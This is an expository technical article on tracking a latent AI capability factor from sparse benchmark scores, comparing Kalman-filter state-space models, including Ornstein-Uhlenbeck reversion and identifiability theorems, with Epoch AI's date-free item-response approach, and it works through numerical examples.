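# Tracking a hidden general-capability factor with a Kalman filter, and whether its parameters can be identified

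## What is being estimated, and from what data

Developers and outside evaluators measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Each benchmark covers a limited range of skills and difficulty, so researchers who want to follow AI progress over several years combine scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. They can't observe this number, the capability factor θ, directly. They infer it from the scores, much as psychologists infer general ability from a person's results on several tests, and then estimate how fast it is rising. Scores also change for reasons unrelated to capability, so any estimate of the pace of progress depends on how much of the change reflects capability.

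### What goes into a score

Part of the error in a score is sampling error. A model that solves half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, might do slightly better or worse on another 500 tasks of the same kind. The standard error for a score s on n tasks is √(s(1 − s)/n), or 2.2 percentage points here.

Test procedure can affect a score far more than the luck of individual answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects and runs benchmarks, tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The mean score was 55%, give or take 3 points, whereas Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings such as the prompt, which evaluators often do not report. Averaging over 16 runs reduces the effect of luck but does not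 correct for a difference in procedure. Strict answer formats can also distort scores, because a model loses the point whenever its answer does not have the required form. For this reason Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, scored 15% on the same benchmark, below the 25% expected from blind guessing.

When a model acts as an agent, its benchmark score depends partly on the scaffold, the surrounding software that lets the model use tools and recover from errors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, therefore treats the model and scaffold together as the thing being tested. An ability estimate from such a benchmark partly reflects the scaffold.

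### Why researchers use one number

No benchmark has scores for every model, and two models often have no benchmark in common. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, therefore estimates one θ per model from all the available scores.

Another, statistical reason is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap to compare, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.82. Krakauer then took the 19 models that had scores on all of five well-known benchmarks and computed the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. It captured 90% of the variation, compared with typically 40 to 60% on batteries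 of human cognitive tests.

Some of that 90% probably reflects the passage of time. Developers design each model to improve on the last, so later models tend to score higher on every benchmark, and two benchmarks can correlate strongly for that reason alone. Developers also train on overlapping text and aim at the same well-known tests, which can raise the correlations further. The correlations are therefore good evidence that one number summarises the scores well, but much weaker evidence that one underlying ability causes them. Krakauer takes this distinction from the long dispute over general intelligence in humans, in which many psychologists accept the summary but reject the cause. A summary may be enough for tracking progress if its meaning stays the same from year to year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, concede that one number cannot fully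 describe a model, but they chose it because it was the simplest thing to try.

### A table that is four-fifths empty

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, uses a dataset that is a good example of the available data. It covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contains only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or 19.5%. The average model has about seven scores, and the average benchmark has about 35. The data were even sparser before Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The data stop at 17 November 2025, according to an Epoch AI blog post with the same title as the paper, so they include no models from 2026.

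The columns range from LAMBADA, a word-prediction test from June 2016, to DeepResearch Bench, a test of research agents from June 2025. Few models have scores on both the oldest and newest tests, and filling the gaps would add little. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and so would many far better models. Recent models all come close to full marks on the old tests.

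*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and lie near the highest level that any model has reached. By this definition, 29 of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were saturated more often than newer ones. When a benchmark saturates, evaluators move to harder tests, so the set of informative benchmarks changes from year to year. Krakauer calls this changing set a moving battery.

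When the table is sorted by date, the filled cells therefore lie roughly along the diagonal, with old models on old tests and new models on new ones. The Stanford chapter describes the same pattern within a single benchmark, LiveCodeBench, whose table of 72 models by 1,055 programming problems is 88.8% full because older models faced only the earlier problems. Such cells are missing by design, and the gaps are informative because newer models tend to be more capable. Averaging each year's scores would hide progress whenever evaluators introduced harder tests. To avoid this, an analyst can estimate the benchmarks' difficulty and the models' capability together, using models that took both an older and a newer test to link the two tests. Epoch AI's *Overview* says that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its continuously updated capability scale, combines 41 benchmarks in this way.

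Each row of the table is one release with one date, so a model's seven or so scores are all readings of the same θ. The table has no later readings of a model after it has changed. When Ho and colleagues found several results for a model under different settings, they kept only the highest, which leaves one score per cell and discards information about how much the results varied.

### Two equations

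A state-space model describes data of this kind with a pair of equations. One describes how the hidden quantity moves between two dates a gap Δ apart:

$$\theta_t = m_t + \varphi\,(\theta_{t-\Delta} - m_{t-\Delta}) + w_t, \qquad w_t \sim N(0, q)$$

Capability today is the sum of its long-run level or trend m, what remains of its earlier deviation from m, and a new random change w. The variance of w is the process noise q, which measures real but unpredictable change in capability. The persistence φ = exp(−κΔ) is the fraction of a deviation that remains after a time gap Δ, and κ is the speed of mean reversion, the rate at which deviations fade.

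The other equation describes how θ produces a score on benchmark b:

$$y_{b,t} = \alpha_b\,(\theta_t - D_b) + v_{b,t}, \qquad v_{b,t} \sim N(0, r)$$

The difficulty D is the capability at which a model should score 50%, and the slope α sets how steeply the score rises around that point. The last term, with variance r, is measurement noise, the part of a score that does not reflect θ. The score y is on the log-odds scale, ln(s/(1 − s)), because percentages are capped at 100 and cannot keep rising linearly with capability. An increase of 1 on that scale takes a model from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%, which is why a nearly saturated benchmark does little to distinguish models. Scores of exactly 0 or 100% have no finite log-odds, so *The Price of Intelligence* moves them inward by a tenth of a percentage point before the conversion.

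An American Mathematical Society column on these methods begins with an object on an imperfect scale. A person who usually weighs 70 kg and steps on a bathroom scale every morning illustrates the full model, because body weight changes too. Process noise is the day-to-day change in true weight caused by meals, illness and exercise. Measurement noise is the scale's error, which might be half a kilogram high one morning and a little low the next. If the person is 2 kg heavier after a holiday, their weight drifts back towards 70 kg, which is called mean reversion. The parameter φ is the fraction of the excess that remains after each day. If φ is 0.9, 1.8 kg of the excess remains the next morning and about half of it after a week.

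Suppose the reading jumps from 70.0 to 70.8. If q is large and r is small, the person has probably gained weight, but if q is small and r is large, the scale is probably off. The Kalman filter, which updates the estimate of a hidden state with each new reading, divides the jump between these two explanations in proportions that depend on q and r. To use the filter, we have to know both variances beforehand or estimate them from the same readings.

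### Identifiable in principle and in practice

Whether anyone can estimate the parameters depends on whether they are identifiable, a word with two senses. Parameters are identifiable in principle if no two different sets of values imply the same distribution of data. An analyst with unlimited readings could then work them out exactly. Barraquand and Gibaud (2025), in *Identifiability of linear stochastic state-space models with application to ecology*, describe a model of lapwing numbers that fails this condition because the birth rate and the survival rate of young birds appear only as a product. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the distribution of bird counts unchanged, so a longer survey would not help separate them.

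Parameters are identifiable in practice if the data are enough to estimate them usefully. This is a matter of degree, and it can fail even when the parameters are identifiable in principle. For the bathroom-scale model, in which a single hidden series reverts to its mean and every reading carries independent noise, Barraquand and Gibaud prove that φ, q and r are all identifiable in principle. Yet ecologists who had simulated data from the same model kept getting bad estimates. An overestimate of the measurement noise offset an underestimate of the process noise, or the reverse, and the fit looked fine either way. Barraquand and Gibaud think the most likely cause is series that are too short or vary too little. The same problem could arise with benchmark data, where the number of dated releases is modest, even if the parameters are proven identifiable in principle.

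### What moves

The meaning of the subscript t in the equations is not obvious for AI models. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed after release, so its θ is constant and its q is zero unless a company swaps the model behind an online service without notice. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows that statistical models of test responses can detect such changes. Epoch AI's 16 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet provide information about measurement noise but none about process noise.

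Claims about the pace of AI progress mostly concern the frontier, which Ho and colleagues define as the models that set a new record for estimated capability when they were released. They find that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), where one unit is a little less than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Process noise here is the uneven size and timing of record-setting releases across the industry. The equation for θ does not quite fit this series, because a normally distributed w allows declines and a record cannot fall. Also, if a model sets a record through a lucky set of scores, the error stays in the series until a better model is released, and until then it looks the same as a real, lasting gain.

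Scores in one developer's series of models can fall. On the same scale, OpenAI's o1 scores 2.28 at its high setting, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released later, scores 2.09. The score fell because GPT-4.5 is a different kind of product, one that does not work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, not because OpenAI had become worse at building models. Process noise in a developer's series therefore includes commercial decisions about size, price and design as well as the successes and failures of research. The frontier series would leave out GPT-4.5.

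A single model does change during training. Here t counts training steps, and process noise is the real gain or loss of ability between two saved copies. This setting is closest to the bathroom scale. The developer can save copies as often as it likes and test each one repeatedly to estimate directly at least the run-to-run part of r. Public tables do not contain such data, and Epoch AI tests only the chat version of each model it evaluates.

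A filter run over all 179 releases in date order would track none of these. Consecutive releases would come from different companies and price classes, so q would absorb the capability gap between a flagship model and a budget model released in the same week.

The question is whether we can separate real change from measurement noise in benchmark results well enough to support a claim that AI progress has sped up. Control engineers and financial analysts usually treat a hidden quantity like the capability θ as a state that changes over time, and estimate it with a filter. *Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network* (2026) describes the Kalman filter as optimal when the process is linear and Gaussian. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead follows educational testing, giving each model one fixed capability and making no assumption about release dates. Krakauer doubts that a single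 scale will keep describing the models, because the share of variation captured by one factor fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. However, the 64% figure is based on only four models.

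## The case for tracking capability as a moving state

Epoch AI puts o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024, at 136.6 on the ECI, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since that month, so the width of the interval equals more than four months of progress. Analysts could narrow it by running more benchmarks on the model or by using its release date. The date helps because they also have scores for the models that came before and after it, and frontier capability probably doesn't jump up and down from month to month. The Kalman filter uses that information systematically.

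### What the dates add

Ho and colleagues estimate each model's capability without using its release date, and look for a trend only afterwards. If a model has four scores, its estimate is based on those four, even if its developer released a well-tested predecessor three months earlier. A Kalman filter starts from the predecessor's estimated capability, forecasts capability at the new release date with an error bar, and then adjusts the forecast using the new scores. The fewer or noisier those scores are, the more weight the forecast gets.

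This is especially useful for record-setting models, whose scores are often partly due to luck. A filter moves a surprising record part of the way back towards the forecast, by an amount that depends on how noisy such readings usually are.

A Kalman filter can handle uneven release dates and missing scores. On Epoch AI's list of frontier models, OpenAI's o1 came 96 days after o1-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 104 days after o1, and OpenAI's o3 came only 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro. The filter's uncertainty grows with the gap between releases, so scores move the estimate more after a long gap than after a short one. If nobody ran a benchmark on a model, the filter leaves that benchmark out for that model instead of requiring a guessed score. Running the filter past the last release forecasts future capability, with an error bar that widens the further ahead it goes.

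The Kalman smoother is a companion method for questions about the past. *Time-varying Learning and Content Analytics via Sparse Factor Analysis* (2013), which tracks what students know, describes the filter as a forward pass through the data and the smoother as a backward pass over the results. The filter uses only the scores up to each date, and the backward pass uses later scores to correct earlier estimates. An analyst has only the filter for estimating how good the newest model is, but should use the smoother to check whether progress sped up in 2024, since the releases of 2025 are also evidence about 2024.

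If its equations and parameters are correct, the Kalman filter extracts all the information about the hidden capability that the scores so far contain. *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) describes the filter as "the exact posterior recursion for linear-Gaussian state-space models", meaning that it computes the full probability distribution of the hidden state given the data so far, without approximation.

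### Students first, AI models not yet

Education researchers have tracked students this way for more than a decade. A student who uses a tutoring program answers different questions than other students do, at irregular times, and learns or forgets in between. *Back to the Basics* (2016) therefore treats ability as a random walk, a quantity that moves by unpredictable steps with no tendency in any direction, and makes the variance of the change proportional to the time elapsed. *Variational Temporal IRT* (2023) also uses a random walk. It turns each answer into a bell curve over the student's ability at that moment, then uses the walk to combine the curves across time.

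Ekanadham and Karklin (2017), in *T-SKIRT*, measured how much this helps. They took about a million answers that 6,300 students gave over roughly four months, and predicted each answer from the same student's earlier ones. A model with fixed ability was right 72.0% of the time, and the same model with drifting ability was right 74.2% of the time. The gain comes from discounting old evidence. If a question has slope α and ability drifts with variance ν² per unit of time, an answer from τ units ago enters the calculation with the smaller slope

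$$\tilde\alpha = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2\nu^2\tau}}$$

so that it says less and less about the student's ability today. Two percentage points is a real gain but a modest one, and an earlier attempt to combine the two approaches, which Ekanadham and Karklin discuss, had found no benefit.

Christie, Cook and Rafferty's *Uncertainty-preserving deep knowledge tracing with state-space models* uses data that look more like benchmark data. The 157,338 pupils each took six mathematics tests over two school years, with about 52 questions per test. All the answers in one sitting are readings of the same hidden state, just as all of a model's benchmark scores are, and the next sitting is months later. Christie and colleagues built a neural-network filter for these data. It predicted answers better than two simple methods and slightly worse than two larger neural networks, but unlike all four,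 it also gave a measure of its uncertainty. For one simulated student, the uncertainty stopped shrinking after about 40 answers, because by then the student's possible learning between answers added as much uncertainty as each new answer removed.

The analogy with AI is imperfect because a student is the same person at every test, whereas a developer's next model may have a different design and price. The assumption that capability carries over from one test to the next is therefore much safer for students.

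As of December 2026, there seems to be no published Kalman filter for a general index of AI capability. *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* combines the filter with language models, but its hidden state is how a single model adapts to the examples it has been given, not capability across releases. Ho and colleagues mention that some leaderboards rank models by Elo scores. In this system, which comes from chess, a player's rating moves by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and expected result, which makes it a rough filter with a constant step size and no error bar.

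The most similar work on AI is probably *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which reanalyses data from METR, an organisation that rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human. It models ability as a curve over time, but it fits the whole curve at once instead of updating an estimate with each release. The choice of curve matters more than the data, because straight, accelerating and levelling-off curves lead to very different forecasts and the data give little reason to prefer one of them. A capability filter requires a similar choice, since it needs an equation for how capability changes.

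### Reversion to a trend

The equation for θ in a state-space model usually comes from the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which physicists first used for the velocity of a particle slowed by friction. Let x = θ − m be the distance between capability and its trend m. Over a very short time dt, x changes by

$$dx = -\kappa x\,dt + \sigma\,dB$$

The first term pulls x back towards zero, more strongly the further x is from zero. The second adds random shocks, and σ sets their size. B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose change over a time Δ is normally distributed with variance Δ.

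Models come out on particular dates, so an analyst needs the change over a whole gap Δ. Multiplying x by e^{κt} cancels the pull and leaves only the shocks:

$$d\left(e^{\kappa t}x\right) = \sigma e^{\kappa t}\,dB$$

Adding up both sides from t − Δ to t and dividing by e^{κt} gives

$$x_t = e^{-\kappa\Delta}\,x_{t-\Delta} + \sigma\int_{t-\Delta}^{t} e^{-\kappa(t-s)}\,dB_s$$

The first part is what remains of the old deviation, so the persistence is φ = exp(−κΔ). The integral is the sum of the shocks since then, each of which has been fading since it struck. It has a normal distribution with mean zero, and its variance is the process noise:

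$$q = \sigma^2\int_0^{\Delta} e^{-2\kappa u}\,du = \frac{\sigma^2\left(1-e^{-2\kappa\Delta}\right)}{2\kappa}$$

Binkowski, He and colleagues (2021) derive the same formulas differently in *On the Parameter Estimation in the Schwartz-Smith's Two-Factor Model*. They divide the gap into n short steps, multiply the deviation by 1 − κΔ/n at each step, and let n go to infinity, so that the product of these factors converges to exp(−κΔ).

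These formulas are exact for a gap of any length. Two steps of 50 days give the same forecast and variance as one step of 100 days, so adding an intermediate date with no release doesn't change the result. Suppose κ is 1 per year and σ² is 20 squared index points per year. Then 78% of a deviation remains after a quarter, half after about eight months, and 37% after a year. The process noise variance q is 3.9 over a quarter and 8.6 over a year, and it never exceeds σ²/(2κ), which is 10. When κ is very small, q is close to σ²Δ and the process is almost a random walk.

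Binkowski and colleagues study commodity prices, which can revert to a fixed level because a high price attracts new suppliers, whose output brings the price down again. Any reversion in capability has to be towards a rising trend. If capability stood at 160 and reverted to a fixed long-run average of 140 with κ = 1, the forecast for next year would be 147, which would mean that AI models were about to become much worse. Reversion to a rising trend is plausible because a developer can get ahead of the trend by adopting a new training method early or by spending heavily on one model. Part of that lead is progress that would have come later anyway, so the next few releases add less.

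### After an unusually strong model

Reversion to a trend is only one way in which capability might move. Another is a random walk with drift, in which capability rises by a fixed average amount per year, plus shocks that never fade. A more flexible model also lets the slope move:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-\Delta} + \Delta\,s_{t-\Delta} + w_t, \qquad s_t = s_{t-\Delta} + u_t$$

Here s is the current rate of progress, and u is a random change in that rate.

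The three differ most in what they imply after a surprise. Suppose the trend rises 14 points a year and is now at 160, and a new model's true capability is 166. The table shows the forecast for a year later and how the error bar grows, using κ = 1 and σ² = 20 as before. For the moving slope, it assumes that the surprise has raised the estimated rate of progress from 14 to 16 points a year, and that the rate wanders with a variance of 4 per year.

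| How capability moves | Forecast after 1 year | Rise over that year | Standard deviation after 1 year | Standard deviation after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverts to the trend | 176.2 | 10.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Random walk with drift | 180 | 14 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Moving slope | 182 | 16 | 4.6 | 16.3 |

So the same strong model is a reason to expect slower, unchanged or faster progress, depending on what the analyst assumed beforehand. Only the version with a moving slope has a term for acceleration. In the other two versions, a run of strong models counts as a series of lucky shocks unless the analyst changes the trend or the drift by hand.

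Each of the three can fail under some conditions. Reversion works badly if the trend is wrong. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year since September 2024. An analyst who had taken that as the trend would have expected the reasoning models' lead to fade, but it has grown by about 8 points a year. The random walk can stray without limit. *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model* (2025), which reviews similar methods for tracking the political positions of members of the US Congress, warns that the variance accumulates and can make later positions look too extreme. It also reports that a straight line for each politician captures most of the movement, which favors starting with a simple model. The moving slope can follow a real acceleration, but it adds another variance to estimate, and a few lucky scores can look like an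 acceleration.

### One release, step by step

The filter repeats the same steps at every release, whichever equation the analyst chooses. Here θ̂ is the estimate after the previous release, and P is its variance. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck version comes first.

The filter begins by predicting. It moves the estimate along the trend, shrinks the old deviation, and adds the process noise to the variance:

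$$\hat\theta^-_t = m_t + \varphi\,(\hat\theta_{t-\Delta} - m_{t-\Delta}), \qquad P^-_t = \varphi^2 P_{t-\Delta} + q$$

The minus sign marks values from before the new scores arrive. For each benchmark b the filter then computes the innovation, which is the actual score minus the predicted score, both on the log-odds scale:

$$e_b = y_b - \alpha_b\,(\hat\theta^-_t - D_b)$$

With several benchmarks, e is a column of innovations and α a column of slopes. An error in the forecast of θ shifts all the innovations together, while measurement noise affects them separately, so their covariance matrix is

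$$L = P^-_t\,\alpha\alpha^\top + R$$

where R holds the measurement-noise variances on its diagonal. The gain K says how far the estimate should move for each unit of innovation:

$$K = P^-_t\,\alpha^\top L^{-1}$$

Finally the filter updates the estimate and its variance:

$$\hat\theta_t = \hat\theta^-_t + K e, \qquad P_t = (1-K\alpha)\,P^-_t$$

If the model has no score on a benchmark, the analyst deletes that benchmark's row from y, α and D, and its row and column from R. If the model has no scores, the filter skips the update and uses its prediction as the estimate.

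Suppose, for example, that a developer releases a flagship model every quarter and that its capability follows a random walk with drift, so φ is 1. The last estimate was 156.5, with a standard deviation of 2 (a variance of 4). Capability should rise by 3.5 points per quarter, based on the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds at the frontier, and the process noise has a variance of 5. The forecast is therefore 160, with a variance of 4 + 5 = 9.

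The new model's scores arrive and, taken together, put it at 166, with a standard deviation of 4. The innovation is 6 points, and the gain is

$$K = \frac{9}{9+16} = 0.36$$

The new estimate is 160 + 0.36 × 6 = 162.2. Its variance is 0.64 × 9 = 5.8, so its standard deviation is 2.4. The filter attributes about a third of the surprise to capability and the rest to noise.

If the reading's standard deviation were 2 instead of 4, the gain would be 9/13, or 0.69, and the estimate would be 164.2. With the same scores, the part of the jump that counts as unexpected progress would almost double, from 2.2 points to 4.2. The gain depends only on the ratio of the variances, so doubling all of them in the original example would keep the gain at 0.36 and leave the estimate unchanged, but widen the error bar.

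It isn't obvious which figure to use. Epoch AI's intervals for its frontier models from o1-mini to o3 correspond to standard deviations between roughly 0.9 and 1.5. A standard deviation of 1.5 would give a gain of 0.8 and an estimate of 164.8. But if something in the test setup raised or lowered all of a model's scores together, the scores would still be consistent with one another, and an interval based on that consistency would be too narrow.

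A gap in releases also raises the gain. If the developer had skipped a quarter, the forecast would be 163.5 with a variance of 14, and the gain would be 0.47. Extra benchmarks reduce the noise. Suppose the reading of 166 came from one benchmark, and another benchmark with the same standard deviation of 4 put the model at 158. If their errors are independent, the filter weights the forecast and each reading by the inverse of its variance and gives an estimate of 161.1, with a standard deviation of 2.1.

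With a drift of 3.5 points a quarter, the estimate of 162.2 gives a forecast of 176.2 a year later. The variance grows to 5.8 + 4 × 5 = 25.8, which gives a 90% interval from about 168 to 185. The interval would be wider if it included uncertainty about the drift, which is treated here as known exactly.

Real scores fit the equations only approximately. *Time-varying Learning and Content Analytics via Sparse Factor Analysis* points out that individual answers are either right or wrong, so their errors can't follow a bell curve and the ordinary filter doesn't apply to them directly. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which corrects a tutoring model's errors on particular questions, uses an approximation in which an answer with a probability p of being right carries information p(1 − p). For a benchmark of 500 tasks, this gives 125 units of information at a score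 of 50% but only about 10 at a score of 98%. Setting the measurement noise this way automatically gives nearly saturated benchmarks little weight. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination* also shows that if the hidden quantity doesn't move, which is the special case where q is zero, the smoother reduces to a weighted average that pulls uncertain estimates towards a common value.

### Learning the parameters from the innovations

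The filter needs φ, q and r before it can start, and nobody knows them. The usual solution is to try many values and keep those under which the filter's forecasts fit best. For given parameter values, the filter predicts that each innovation e_t comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance L_t. The log-likelihood adds up how probable the actual innovations were:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left[\ln(2\pi L_t) + \frac{e_t^2}{L_t}\right]$$

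This formula is for one reading per date. With several benchmarks, the determinant of the matrix L_t replaces L_t in the first term, and eᵀL⁻¹e replaces the squared error over the variance. The second term penalises innovations that are large compared with their predicted variance. The first term penalises large predicted variances, so an analyst can't improve the fit simply by inflating them.

In the example, L is 25 if the reading's standard deviation is 4, and 13 if it is 2. An innovation of 6 is 1.4 times as probable with the larger standard deviation, so this release is mild evidence that the scores are noisy. An innovation of 2 would have been mild evidence that they are not.

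However, the analyst can't tell from one innovation how much of its variance comes from process noise and how much from measurement noise. L is 4 + 5 + 16 = 25 with a process noise of 5 and a measurement noise of 16, and 4 + 17 + 4 = 25 with a process noise of 17 and a measurement noise of 4. Both settings fit the new reading equally well, but the first gives an estimate of 162.2 and the second gives 165.0. To choose between them, the analyst has to wait for the next release. If capability did reach 166, the next reading should be around 169.5. If the developer was only lucky and true capability was 160, it should be around 163.5. The analyst can separate q from r using the innovations only because real change carries over into later readings and independent noise does not.

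Binkowski and colleagues call the parameter values that maximise ℓ conditional maximum likelihood estimates. The word refers to the way the likelihood is put together. The probability of a whole series of scores equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Each term in ℓ is one of these conditional probabilities. Multiplied together they give the probability of the entire series, so conditioning throws no information away. (In educational testing, conditional likelihood usually means something else, a calculation that removes each person's ability by conditioning on their total score.)

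### What the theorems guarantee

Mathematicians have proved that this procedure finds the true parameters of a hidden Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process if the series is long enough and certain other conditions hold. Benchmark data meet those conditions only in part.

Kutoyants (2019), in *On Parameter Estimation of Hidden Ergodic Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process*, considers an observer who continuously watches a noisy signal driven by a hidden process. The observer wants to estimate the speed of mean reversion, the size of the hidden shocks, or the strength of the link between the hidden process and the signal, and knows the other two. Kutoyants (2023), in *Hidden Ergodic Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process and Adaptive Filter*, states the main theorem for this setting. As the observation time T grows, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true value. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T and approaches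 a normal distribution, and in the limit no other estimator does better. The theorem requires that the hidden process reverts to its mean, that neither the shocks nor the link is zero, and that different parameter values lead to detectably different behaviour.

The theorem also takes the measurement noise as known. This assumption is harmless in continuous time, because the observer can calculate the noise variance exactly from the roughness of even a short stretch of signal. Benchmark scores arrive only a few times a year, so the noise variance can't be calculated from them this way. The assumption matters here because changing the measurement noise moved the estimate from 162.2 to 164.2.

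The result closest to benchmark data is in discrete time. Kutoyants (2023), in *Hidden AR Process and Adaptive Kalman Filter*, assumes equally spaced readings, a persistence strictly between −1 and 1, and positive variances for both kinds of noise. With the slope α fixed, simple averages of the products of successive changes in the readings give estimates of the persistence, the process noise and the measurement noise together. These estimates converge to the true values, with a mean squared error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/T. The persistence must also be nonzero, because at zero the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The slope has to be fixed because it appears only in a product with the size of the hidden shocks.

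Kutoyants makes these simple estimates more accurate by computing a rough value from an early part of the series and then correcting it with the innovations from the rest. When only the size of the hidden shocks is unknown, the corrected estimate has the smallest error that theory allows in a long series. It also takes far less computation than the maximum likelihood estimate, which requires running the filter again for every candidate value.

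In *Parameter estimation in a fully coupled partially observed Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process*, Gaudlitz and Gökalp (2026) extend the theory to systems in which the observed signal also influences the hidden one. They prove that the maximum likelihood estimate of the link between the two is consistent and asymptotically normal if the system is stable and every other parameter is known. In 1,000 simulated runs, the error fell at the predicted rate of 1/√T.

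A benchmark score doesn't change the model that earned it, so the simpler theory without feedback seems right for benchmarks. This is less clear for a developer's whole series of models, because a poor score may lead the developer to train its next model to do better on that test. Gaudlitz and Gökalp note that without feedback, the data can't distinguish a positive link from a negative one of the same size. This is harmless for benchmarks, because better models get higher scores, so the link is positive.

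All these theorems concern a process that fluctuates around zero, so an analyst would have to know the trend in capability and subtract it before applying them. They also exclude the random walk with drift and the moving slope, because neither reverts to anything. They describe what happens as T goes to infinity, so they are of little use for a series that covers a few years. Kutoyants's continuous-time formula for the information in the data shows roughly how uncertain an estimate of κ would be. Suppose the true κ is 1 per year and someone could observe capability continuously, with no measurement noise. Even after ten years, the standard error of κ would be about 0.45, so the half-life of a deviation could be anything from about four months to more than five years.

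## The case for estimating each model separately

A Kalman filter's estimates depend on the equation and variances the analyst chooses. Epoch AI avoids both choices by leaving time out of its calculation, so anyone who wants a trend has to fit one to the finished estimates.

### Keeping the trend out of the measurement

Estimates that already lean towards steady progress are hard to use as evidence of whether progress has sped up. Suppose that the developer in the worked example of the filter makes a discovery that lifts all its later quarterly flagships by 6 points, on top of the usual 3.5 points a quarter. With a process noise of 5 and a measurement noise of 16, the filter's estimate includes on average 2.2 of those 6 points at the first release, 3.7 at the second, 4.7 at the third and 5.2 at the fourth, so a sudden jump looks like a year of faster growth. The smoother blurs the jump in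 both directions, because the high scores after it also raise the estimates from before it.

Fitting an ordinary regression line through filtered estimates also produces an error bar that is too narrow, because the regression treats the points as independent. The filter has pulled each estimate towards a forecast based on the previous ones, so the points lie closer to a smooth path than the models' own scores justify.

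Using release dates can also give models with identical scores different rankings. Suppose two models' scores alone put each at 166, with a standard deviation of 4. One was released when the forecast was 160, and the other a year later, when it was 174. If the forecast variance is 9 in both cases, the filter puts them at 162.2 and 171.1, almost 9 points apart. A forecaster may accept that gap, since the later model's scores were probably unlucky, but it would be hard to defend in a public ranking.

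Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability rose roughly in a straight line over time. Their statistical model used no dates, so it did not assume this trend. Their tests for acceleration therefore start from estimates that the model had not already pulled toward steady growth.

An analyst can avoid the circularity of working in two steps by making the rate of progress a parameter of the state-space model and estimating it together with the capabilities. But the result still depends on the equation for how capability changes over time, and analysts disagree about that equation. If the capabilities are estimated from scores alone, each analyst can fit a different trend to the same published numbers.

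### Ability minus difficulty

The method comes from educational testing, where students often sit different versions of an exam. The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. A test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - \beta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

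Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters.

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, explain why many psychologists give this model a special status. The odds of a correct answer are e^(θ − β). Dividing one test-taker's odds by another's on the same question gives

$$\frac{e^{\theta_1-\beta}}{e^{\theta_2-\beta}} = e^{\theta_1-\theta_2}$$

and the difficulty cancels. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. It means that any set of questions with known difficulties leads to the same comparison between two test-takers, apart from sampling error. That would be very useful for a table of benchmark results that is four-fifths empty, because two models could be compared fairly without having taken the same tests.

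The Rasch model also justifies ranking by the number of correct answers. For a test-taker who gets S questions right, the probability of the whole pattern of answers is

$$\frac{e^{\theta S}\; e^{-\sum_j Y_j\beta_j}}{\prod_j \left(1+e^{\theta-\beta_j}\right)}$$

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The answers affect the part that contains θ only through their total, S. Once we know how many answers were right, knowing which ones tells us nothing more about ability.

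Real questions differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The two-parameter model therefore gives each question its own slope a, making the probability of a correct answer σ(a(θ − β)). The relevant total then gives steeper questions more weight, so a plain percentage loses information.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether to allow unequal slopes. Rasch's followers think a proper test must fit his model, and they discard questions that don't, because with unequal slopes a comparison between two people depends on the questions they were asked. Others think a statistical model should describe the data, and that discarding questions wastes evidence. Epoch AI takes the second position, and has little choice given its benchmarks.

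### What a slope means

The ECI applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\left(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\right)$$

Here C is the capability factor θ of model m, and D and α are the difficulty and slope of benchmark b. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

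| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
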